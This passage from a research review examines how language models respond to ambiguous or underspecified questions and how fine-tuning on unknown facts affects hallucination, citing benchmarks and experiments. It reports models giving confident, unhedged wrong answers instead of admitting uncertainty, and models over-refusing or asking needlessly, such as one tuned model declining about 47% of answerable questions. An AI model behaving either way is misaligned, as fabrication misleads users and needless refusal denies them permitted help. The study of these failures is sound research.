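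| Benchmark | GPT-4o, overlap | GPT-4o, judge | Gemini, overlap | Gemini, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

Only Gemini's word-overlap score on TriviaQA fell. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the quiz questions already containing the information needed to answer them. But the judge's score for the same answers rose by 3.3 points, so the fall may reflect how Gemini worded its answers rather than how many it got right.

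These gains are an upper bound because the rewriter had seen the expected answers. Given the *Simpsons* question and the answer "1989", it could specify the prime-time show, whereas an assistant wouldn't have the answer to guide it.

Knowing the answer also lets the rewriter make a question easier. With "Manchester City" in the prompt, it could turn "Who is the richest club in the championship?" into a question about the English club that Sheikh Mansour of Abu Dhabi bought in 2008, which nearly reveals the answer. Huang and colleagues checked for leaks by measuring how many words the new questions shared with the answers, and found little overlap (around 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1). But this check would miss the clue about Sheikh Mansour, which contains neither "Manchester" nor "City". The experiment covered only the flagged questions. Rewriting some clear ones the same way would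 have shown how much such clues help.

### From question sets to instruction tuning

These questions can affect how a model replies to users only if developers train on them. One likely route is instruction tuning, a form of SFT that uses many tasks phrased as instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) converted 62 public datasets into this form to train a model called FLAN. The researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset and formatted each example with one chosen at random. For question answering, a template might add "Answer this question:" before the request and keep the stored answer as the target. The training example would then still give one *Simpsons* date without mentioning the other.

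Later developers reused and enlarged such collections. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes a second wave that combined more datasets and added other languages and written reasoning. The training mixtures for Tülu, a family of open models, also include FLAN data. According to *DynamixSFT* (2025), the Tülu 2 mixture has about 320,000 examples, including 50,000 from FLAN and 50,000 from a version with written reasoning. The Tülu 3 mixture has about 930,000, including 89,000 from FLAN and 10,000 from CoCoNot, a dataset that includes underspecified requests a model shouldn't simply answer. FLAN covers many tasks besides question answering, so we can't tell from these totals how many ambiguous questions the mixtures contain.

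Zhang, Knox and Choi say most directly that instruction-tuned models have been fine-tuned on all of NQ-Open. They wanted to train models to ask clarifying questions and test them on AmbigQA, and they started from the base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned the test answers. They don't name the instruction-tuning collections involved.

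The first link therefore holds for public data. NQ-Open pairs tens of thousands of ambiguous questions with answers of about two words, which state no assumption and mention no other reading. If Zhang and colleagues are right, developers have trained widely used models on all of these questions. The effect on a chatbot's behavior is less clear, because the questions may be a small part of the fine-tuning data, and a model could learn to give two-word answers only to requests that look like quiz questions or searches.

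The companies behind the leading models generally keep their fine-tuning data private. They may have dropped NQ-Open, kept it as it was, or replaced its answers with longer ones that state an assumption. Su and Cardie found that ten models almost always answered AmbigQA's ambiguous questions directly, but this doesn't show which the companies did, because the habit could have come from other parts of the models' training. An outside researcher would need to know how many ambiguous requests the private data contain and what reply is paired with each.

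## How models respond when information is missing

Even when developers keep their fine-tuning data private, anyone can leave something out of a request and see whether the finished model asks about it. In most of these tests, models usually guess. They ask in anywhere from under 1% to more than half of replies, depending on the model, how obvious the gap is and whether the prompt invites questions.

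### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie compared models' ability to recognize ambiguous questions with their tendency to ask for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which annotators had labeled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, with two different prompts. One prompt described the signs of an ambiguous question and asked the model to judge whether the question was ambiguous. The other asked the model to answer the question. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then checked each answer for a clarifying question, and counted replies that included both an answer and a clarifying question as asking.

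The models all date from 2025 or earlier. They include OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Anthropic's Claude models, which are version 3.5 in the paper's text but version 4.5 in one of its tables. The table shows how often, in percent, each model judged questions ambiguous and how often it asked for clarification when answering ambiguous ones, with and without Wikipedia passages in the prompt.

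| Model | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Asked, no passages | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 51.8 | 75.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 80.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.5 | 65.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.2 | 60.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 30.4 | 54.8 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
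| Claude Haiku | 61.6 | 68.7 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 69.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 68.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. They also rarely declined to answer. Su and Cardie describe this as recognizing ambiguity without showing it in the response.

The models may be worse at recognizing ambiguity than that phrase implies, because they also flagged many clear questions. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification on every question it flagged as ambiguous, it would have asked about 725 of the 1,000 questions, including 263 labeled clear. Some questions labeled clear may really be ambiguous, since AmbigQA's annotators often missed answers. But GPT-4o also flagged 65% of the versions that annotators had rewritten to have only one meaning. Qwen2.5-14B flagged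 clear and ambiguous questions at almost the same rate, so its 69.7% shows very little ability to recognize ambiguity. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.1 were best at telling the two apart, but they flagged ambiguous questions only about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones.

The few clarifying questions weren't well targeted either. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so on 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones.

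The results also don't show how many of the other replies were silent guesses. A reply that lists an answer for each reading handles the ambiguity well, but it would count as a direct answer under Su and Cardie's categories.

Adding passages to the prompt, as a search tool might, raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But it made eight of the models less likely to ask about ambiguous questions and left the other two unchanged. It also made six of them less likely to judge such questions ambiguous, with GPT-4o's rate of doing so falling from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie think the models took the passages as a sign that the question had an answer, though the passages could have alerted them to other readings. The page that Natural Questions' annotators had open may have misled them in the same way.

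Asking wouldn't always have led to a correct answer. Even when the question specified a single reading, GPT-4o, the most accurate of the ten models without passages, answered correctly 55.4% of the time. In the earlier calculation for the Giants question, asking is worthwhile only if the model knows the answer more than a third of the time. The two Qwen models were below that level, at 28.3% and 18.5%.

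Models also seem able to detect a problem internally without reliably acting on it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied requests with no valid answer, such as computing cot(−540°), which models often answer anyway. They found a direction in the hidden state (the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt) that separated impossible requests from answerable ones before the model wrote anything. This direction had almost nothing in common with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. Pushing the hidden state along it made models more likely to treat a request as invalid, and pushing the other way made them less likely to. The same may not hold for ambiguous requests, which have several valid answers rather than none.

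### Removing the subject of a question

Underspecified questions tend to get more wrong answers. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analyzed 369,837 questions from 13 question-answering datasets. A language model labeled each question for features such as lack of specificity, and GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of it. The researchers sorted the questions into three risk categories by how many of the six answers were wrong. Questions that lacked specificity had 2.38 times the odds of being in a riskier category, the largest increase for any feature. The researchers call the wrong answers hallucinations, but they scored agreement with a reference answer, so a true answer to another reading of the question could count as one. They also caution that the association doesn't show causation. Vague questions might be harder for other reasons, such as coming from harder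 datasets.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave 142 questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once without its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They told the models to answer accurately and concisely, and collected 710 replies to each form.

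| Reply | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 425 | 226 |
| Wrong answer | 273 | 245 |
| Clarifying question or refusal | 12 | 239 |

When a question's subject was missing, the five models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 31.7% to 35.9%. Among the questions they tried to answer, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. But they tried to answer fewer questions, so the total number of wrong answers fell slightly, while the number of correct answers fell more.

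Removing the subject raised the error rate by about 16 percentage points even when comparing only the 469 cases in which a model answered both forms of the same question, so the increase isn't just a result of the models attempting different questions. The model was right only on the full form in 97 of these cases and only on the shortened form in 20. Fourteen of the 142 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, but leaving these out gives a similar result, with the error rate rising from 34.1% to 48.8%.

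The 97 cases suggest that many of the errors came from information missing from the question rather than gaps in the models' knowledge, but they don't show that the models made things up. The graders used the same answer key for both forms of the question, so the only correct answer to "Of which tribe was this chief?" was Geronimo's tribe, the Apache. "Lakota", which is true of Sitting Bull, would count as wrong, and so would a tribe the model named without assuming a particular chief. The 52.0% therefore includes both presumptive answers and confabulation.

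A grader could separate them if the reply named the chief, but only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to shortened questions (5.7%) stated an assumed subject or mentioned that something was missing. Asking the model afterwards which chief it meant wouldn't be reliable, because it could choose one that fits the answer it had already given.

The wording of the answers gave users little warning of errors. Across shortened and full questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They hedged correct answers only slightly less often. Given one wrong answer and one correct one, a reader judging by the hedging alone would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

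Sadi and colleagues at first marked replies that only asked for the missing information as incorrect, as do the benchmarks that give no credit for asking. The two team members who graded the replies agreed on 92.5% of those they both checked for correctness, but both had graded clarifying questions this way. Before the final analysis, the team reviewed 468 replies with help from an AI assistant and relabeled 247 of them as abstentions. These include 238 of the 239 abstentions on shortened questions in the table. With the original labels, the models would have appeared to attempt almost every shortened question and to get up to 68% of them wrong.

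### Research agents that answer a different question

Long answers with citations make it easier to tell whether a model misread the request or made something up, because a grader can check separately whether the answer is relevant and whether its sources support it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues ran both checks on three research agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools.

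To learn what people leave out of their queries, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers and compared the first wording of each query with the final one. In 176 cases, the final wording included something that the first had lacked. The missing information was a limit on scope (such as a time, place or population) in 45% of these cases, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the agents' answers against the complete questions, which the agents hadn't seen.

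When the questions lacked all three kinds of information, scores for meeting the user's need fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are cited for, went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant.

One question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the question didn't mention the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who were coughing up blood or bleeding in the lungs. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. An answer like this can be accurate and well sourced even though it's about the wrong patients.

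In the citation check, vaguer questions did not produce noticeably more unsupported claims. This suggests that guessing what a user means and fabricating information are failures that can occur separately.

Wen and colleagues conclude that underspecification doesn't lead to more hallucination, but citation precision is too limited a test to establish that. It covers only claims with citations, so an agent could invent any number of uncited facts without lowering its score. They could apply it to only two of the agents and two of the benchmarks, partly because Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't cite its sources explicitly. About half of DR Tulu's citations didn't support its claims even when the question was complete. The lack of a significant change also doesn't rule out a small increase in fabrication. The finding may not apply to chatbots that answer from memory, since they can't look things up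 as these agents could and have no documents to keep their guesses factual.

The agents' searches showed signs of guessing. When the question was vaguer, more of the words in their search queries came from neither the user nor the documents they had already found. Some increase was inevitable, because a vaguer question has fewer specific words to reuse. But the agents also switched topics more often and narrowed their searches less, as they might if they were unsure what the user wanted.

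### Why some models ask more than others

Sadi and colleagues' models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, whereas Su and Cardie's asked for clarification on at most 4.9% of ambiguous questions. The main reason is probably that the gaps in Sadi and colleagues' questions are much easier to notice. AmbigQA's question about Meredith and Derek's wedding looks complete, but "Of which tribe was this chief?" is clearly incomplete because "this chief" doesn't refer to anyone.

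The two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the questions. Wen and colleagues tested the same model on different questions. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in about 2% of runs or fewer when only a preference was missing, and in 13% to 18% when all three kinds of information were missing. On the same vague questions, two other models, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 2% of runs or fewer.

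Instructions also make a large difference to whether models ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real GitHub issues that GPT-4o had shortened to remove most of the detail. The agents almost never asked for the missing details unless the prompt mentioned asking. When it said they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the shortened issues and 8% of the full ones. Llama 3.1 70B asked on 43% and 46%, so its questions had little to do with whether anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when the prompt said asking was critical to success. In a separate test, the agents had to ask questions, and a model with the full issue answered as the user. They resolved up to 74% more issues this way, but still fewer than when they had the full issue from the start.

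The software around a model can also affect how often it asks for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's context and tools. They tested each combination on 48 tasks in which the goal, context or a constraint was unclear or missing. The models asked for clarification in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth.

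The agents rarely asked about missing constraints, though it's hard to ask about a rule when nothing suggests that it exists. When the request left out a rule about what they were allowed to do, they completed the task in 77.5% of runs but followed the rule in only 4.7%.

### Newer closed models

If the prompt lists asking as an option, the newest closed models are good at deciding when to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave models 4,320 problems, such as choosing an apartment for a group. In half of them, the model had enough information to act, sometimes because the same apartment was best whatever the missing preference was. In the other half, it needed to ask about a preference or goal, or to propose changing a requirement that nothing could satisfy.

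OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the wrong decision on about 14% of the problems where it should have acted, but on less than 1% of those where it shouldn't have. For Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet, the figures were about 22% and 4%. In this setting, the models' main fault was asking or proposing changes when they didn't need to.

Models can also make good use of the answers to their questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, told nine models to question a simulated client before writing software. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5% on a test of what the client wanted, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%. Because the instructions required questions, the scores don't show whether the models would have asked without being told to.

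Results for slightly older models suggest that clarifying questions don't become steadily more common with each generation. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed instructions to place pieces, some of which were easy to confuse. When the pieces were described in text, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 1.6% of turns and GPT-5 on 23.8%, but GPT-5.5 on 8.8%. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which tests models on ambiguous programming tasks, nearly all models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer questions than the tasks required. Claude asked slightly fewer with its thinking mode on, so reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily make models ask more.

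None of these tests measured how often GPT-6 or Claude 5 models ask for clarification when a user types an ambiguous factual question without mentioning it, so Su and Cardie's figures for that situation may be out of date.

### Possible causes of the guessing

None of these studies identifies training data as the cause. They all tested finished models, and none compared copies of one model trained on different data. Sadi and colleagues note that their results fit the theory that accuracy-based grading encourages guessing, but they say they didn't test why the models guessed.

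According to Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder perform similarly on fully described issues, but Claude asked about most of the shortened ones when the prompt allowed it, and Qwen asked about none. Coding ability can't explain this difference, so it probably comes from how the companies trained the models. But their training may differ in many ways besides how the data treat ambiguous requests.

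Models may also learn to guess from the ordinary text they are trained on before fine-tuning, because people often guess too. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied about 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in the game Minecraft. Only about 3% of the utterances drew a clarifying question. When an instruction contained an ambiguous phrase such as "the previous one", the builders almost always acted and waited for a correction, which makes sense when moving a block takes only a moment.

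The builders did ask about the task itself, such as whether to repeat a pattern on the other side. Models given the same conversations did the opposite, asking more about ambiguous phrases and less about the task. So even if models learn some of their guessing from human conversation, they don't simply copy people's habits about when to ask.

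## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Schulman argued in 2023 that training a model to give answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess. Several teams have since tested this by training copies of the same model on different facts. Their questions are mostly clear, such as where a person was born, so the model understands the question but doesn't know the answer. The teams agree that training on unknown facts leads to more false answers, but disagree about whether the model learns to make things up or becomes worse at recalling facts it knew before.

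### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not been fine-tuned, on questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata entries. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same kind of question. They recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, for a total of 170 answers per question, and sorted the questions by how often the dataset's answer appeared.

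| Category | Stored answer among top answers | Stored answer among samples | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always | Not needed | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes | Not needed | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never | Sometimes | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never | Never | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

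An answer counted as correct only if it matched the stored one exactly, so the sorting of facts has some errors. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that didn't match, 10 were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the stored answer. Still, no fine-tuned model in their comparison of the categories got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so most of those facts were missing from the model.

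They then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of Unknown questions but keeping the mix of question types the same. They tested the models on questions about other people and places, first when accuracy on a separate development set peaked (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and again after 50 passes, when the models could reproduce every training answer.

### Slow learning and late damage

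The models learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. At the early stopping point, they had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the training set barely changed accuracy at that point.

Accuracy fell with longer training on Unknown examples. A model trained only on these examples answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Over the same period, a model trained only on HighlyKnown examples went from 98.7% to 98.4%, so longer training alone doesn't explain the loss.

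Gekhman and colleagues fitted a line to the test accuracy of all their models after every pass:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. If half the set is Unknown, learning that half should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured drop for such a set was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

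The effect also appeared on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, though it was weaker (3.0 versus 8.3). For instance, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could lower accuracy on questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns to give answers that have no basis in what it knows.

Gekhman and colleagues can't establish from their measurements that fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model more willing to answer, because every training example had an answer and the models already answered every test question. Accuracy did fall on facts the model had known before fine-tuning. They suggest in a footnote that the model may still have the fact but give a wrong answer, or may have forgotten it, and they count both as hallucination.

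They also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know", again in a set that was half Unknown. At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the questions, it got about 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on the real answers. The new labels therefore cut wrong answers by more than half but reduced correct ones by about 7 percentage points. They also prevented the drop in accuracy from longer training, since accuracy on attempted questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

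### A default reply to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain that result with a simple idea. If a model can't connect a training question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by making one good guess for all such questions. They write this blind guess as

P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

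where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target reply or reward for example i, and L is the loss. In SFT, the best P is the mix of replies attached to those examples, as with the 100 copies of the Giants question. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will fall back on this mix whenever it meets an unfamiliar question.

They tested the prediction mainly on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They trained two copies on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for the first copy, and split evenly between B and C for the second. Both copies favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's answers moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second copy's moved towards B and C.

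For TriviaQA, they trained three copies:

- One trained on the correct answer to every question, and gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- One trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and said it more and more often.
- One trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but attached to random questions. It said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not the question was familiar.

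So the number of "I don't know" replies matters less than which questions they go with.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four answer choices scored −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also lost it 3 points, but abstained if there was no penalty for doing so.

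These experiments show that fine-tuning data can determine whether a model invents an answer or admits ignorance. They don't show that fine-tuning is what makes models invent answers, because the model already answered these questions wrongly before fine-tuning, which is how Kang and colleagues identified the questions as unfamiliar. Each fine-tuned copy also learned only one narrow task, so a general assistant might not have a single default response to unfamiliar questions.

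Reward models also have defaults for unfamiliar statements. When all the unfamiliar statements in a reward model's training data were true, it gave high scores to unfamiliar statements in general, including false ones. For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues compared a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's writing with one trained on Llama 2's own. The one trained on GPT-3.5's writing overrated unfamiliar replies, and RL with it led to many more false facts than RL with the other, for about the same number of true ones.

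RL can also teach a model specific falsehoods that it generated itself. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied six open models that reason in writing before they answer, with a reward that depends only on the final answer. If the reasoning contains a false statement and the answer is right, training reinforces both. The models became 4.83 points more likely to pick such statements as the answer to a later multiple-choice question. The effect was just as strong for statements that the models had already retracted in the same reasoning. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. The models seem to have memorized specific errors more than they learned to invent, although rewarding a false statement also made them less likely to abstain when asked about it later.

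### Interference with stored facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that the errors Gekhman and colleagues had found result from forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, then tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Accuracy peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the training data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts.

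They reduced the loss in two ways. In self-distillation, they trained the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy as a "teacher". They then trained on everything with an extra penalty for moving away from the teacher's output probabilities:

loss = task loss + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model)

They set λ to 1, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Their other method froze most of the network and updated only the attention layers, which move information between words.

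| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | Not applicable | 95.8% |

Freezing part of the model protects old facts by keeping the model from learning new ones. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, updating all the attention layers still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one part of those layers. Self-distillation worked in both models. It also helped when the training data was Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Accuracy on known facts there ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard supervised fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, so 7.4 points is about 17 questions.

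To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They reasoned that both kinds should do equal harm if the model were simply learning to answer regardless of what it knows. Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, and by at most 4 points when they had codes.

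| Invented name | Similarity to real cities inside the model before training | Fall in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this by treating the model's memory as a table that pairs an internal vector k for each place with an output direction u for each country. One training step on a new place with country a changes the score of any country y for an old place by

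η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. A code has little overlap with Milan and barely moves it.

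This is good evidence that interference causes the loss of known facts. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model learns a habit of making up answers, because Kaplan and colleagues count an error only when the model had previously answered the question correctly. A model could learn to make up answers when it never knew the real ones and still correctly say that Milan is in Italy. It could also learn to guess only on some kinds of questions, for example about codes but not about cities.

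### Facts that come back

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They trained a small model on short biographies of 2,000 of them and reserved half of those 2,000 for testing. When the fine-tuning questions about one attribute all concerned people who were not in the biographies, accuracy on that attribute more than halved. For birth years, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. They found, however, that much of the lost knowledge was still in the model.

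The overall share of unknown facts affected accuracy less than whether an attribute had any known examples left. When known birth years stayed in the data, accuracy fell slowly at first as the unknown share grew, but after Dang and colleagues removed the known birth years, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy.

The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it produced the answer. That fits Kang and colleagues' account of blind guessing. If no name in the training data helps to predict a birth year, the model can do no better than ignore names and produce a plausible year, and it may then do the same for people it has already learned about. On this reading, the false answers come from a habit tied to particular wording. Dang and colleagues' tests are consistent with this. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording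 but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

The damage was also easy to undo. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then on a small batch of known ones. When that batch made up a fifth of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy improved even for an attribute that the batch left out. The batch contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have still had them after training on the unknown facts but failed to retrieve them.

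Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about admitting ignorance in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 assistant on HotpotQA, and its honesty score fell markedly on a test that includes questions with false premises. A simple classifier could still tell those questions from sound ones using the model's internal state. The honesty score recovered substantially after 60 steps of training on when to refuse.

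Part of that recovery may come from the model refusing questions indiscriminately. In Shi and colleagues' main results, this kind of retraining raised the score on the false-premise questions from 56.5 to 68.6, but the gap between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. Shi and colleagues also didn't sort the training questions by what the model knew, so something other than unknown facts may have suppressed the refusals.

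### Telling a habit from forgetting

The two explanations predict different changes in a model that sometimes says "I don't know". If training on unknown facts teaches the model to invent answers, it should say this less often about things it never knew, while its answers about things it did know could stay correct. If the training makes it forget, it should get more of the known things wrong, but there is no reason to expect it to admit ignorance less often. A good test would measure both effects and include training on unknown facts about random codes, which barely disturbs the facts a model has stored. If training on the codes made the model stop admitting ignorance about obscure real people, forgetting couldn't be the reason.

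Gekhman et al., Kaplan et al. and Dang et al. mainly measured accuracy on known facts. Kang et al. measured "I don't know" replies, but they varied the labels on unfamiliar questions rather than the amount of unknown material. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026), a study of a remedy, comes closest to the full test.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on conversations from Open Assistant, a set of replies written by volunteers. They split each reply into single claims and worked out which ones the model already knew. They then made three versions of the data with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that depend on knowledge, the first version kept only known ones, the second kept equal numbers of known and unknown ones, and the third kept only unknown ones. The table shows what the three models did when asked for biographies of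 500 people.

| Known share of claims in training | Refusals | Share of claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The model trained only on known claims refused over 50 times as often as the one trained only on unknown claims, although the training data for both contained the same number of refusals. Kang and colleagues' account explains this difference, because when the answers contain only known claims, refusals are the main reply paired with unfamiliar material. Forgetting doesn't explain it. This is the best evidence here that training on unknown claims teaches a model to answer when it doesn't know. But it comes from one model and one dataset, and the training replies also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the all-known version and 12.6 in the all-unknown one.

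Both explanations therefore seem right, but for different errors. Interference explains much of the damage to facts the model knew, and a learned default affects how the model responds to questions it could never answer.

### Rewriting the training data to fit the model

As a remedy, Becker and colleagues propose knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, in which every factual claim in a training reply should be one the model knew before fine-tuning. No one can read a model's knowledge directly, so they compared several ways of estimating it.

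The Evidence Rewrite method starts with the model's own reply to the prompt. A pipeline splits the reply into claims, checks them against Wikipedia and drops the unsupported ones. Another model then writes a new reply from the remaining claims. An earlier method, FLAME, trained on the model's own replies without checking them, and in this comparison it did no better than standard SFT.

Recall Rewrite starts with the human reply instead. For each claim that depends on knowledge, a stronger model writes five questions, and the model in training answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. About 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims counted as known. The stronger model then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

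The table shows the results for the 500 biographies. The number of unsupported claims follows from the two rows above it.

| | Standard SFT | Evidence Rewrite | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 6 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 3,663 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 42.3% | 56.2% |
| Unsupported claims, approximate | 9,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims and about half of the supported ones. Becker and colleagues also report a rise in factuality score from 34.1 to 76.4, but the score counts every refusal as fully accurate, so the table is a better guide. Most refusals concerned people about whom the standard model made things up.

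The model also refused too much. In one set of questions, half were unanswerable because they mentioned things that don't exist. The model declined 79% of these, up from 51% with standard SFT, but the published precision figures imply that it also declined about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

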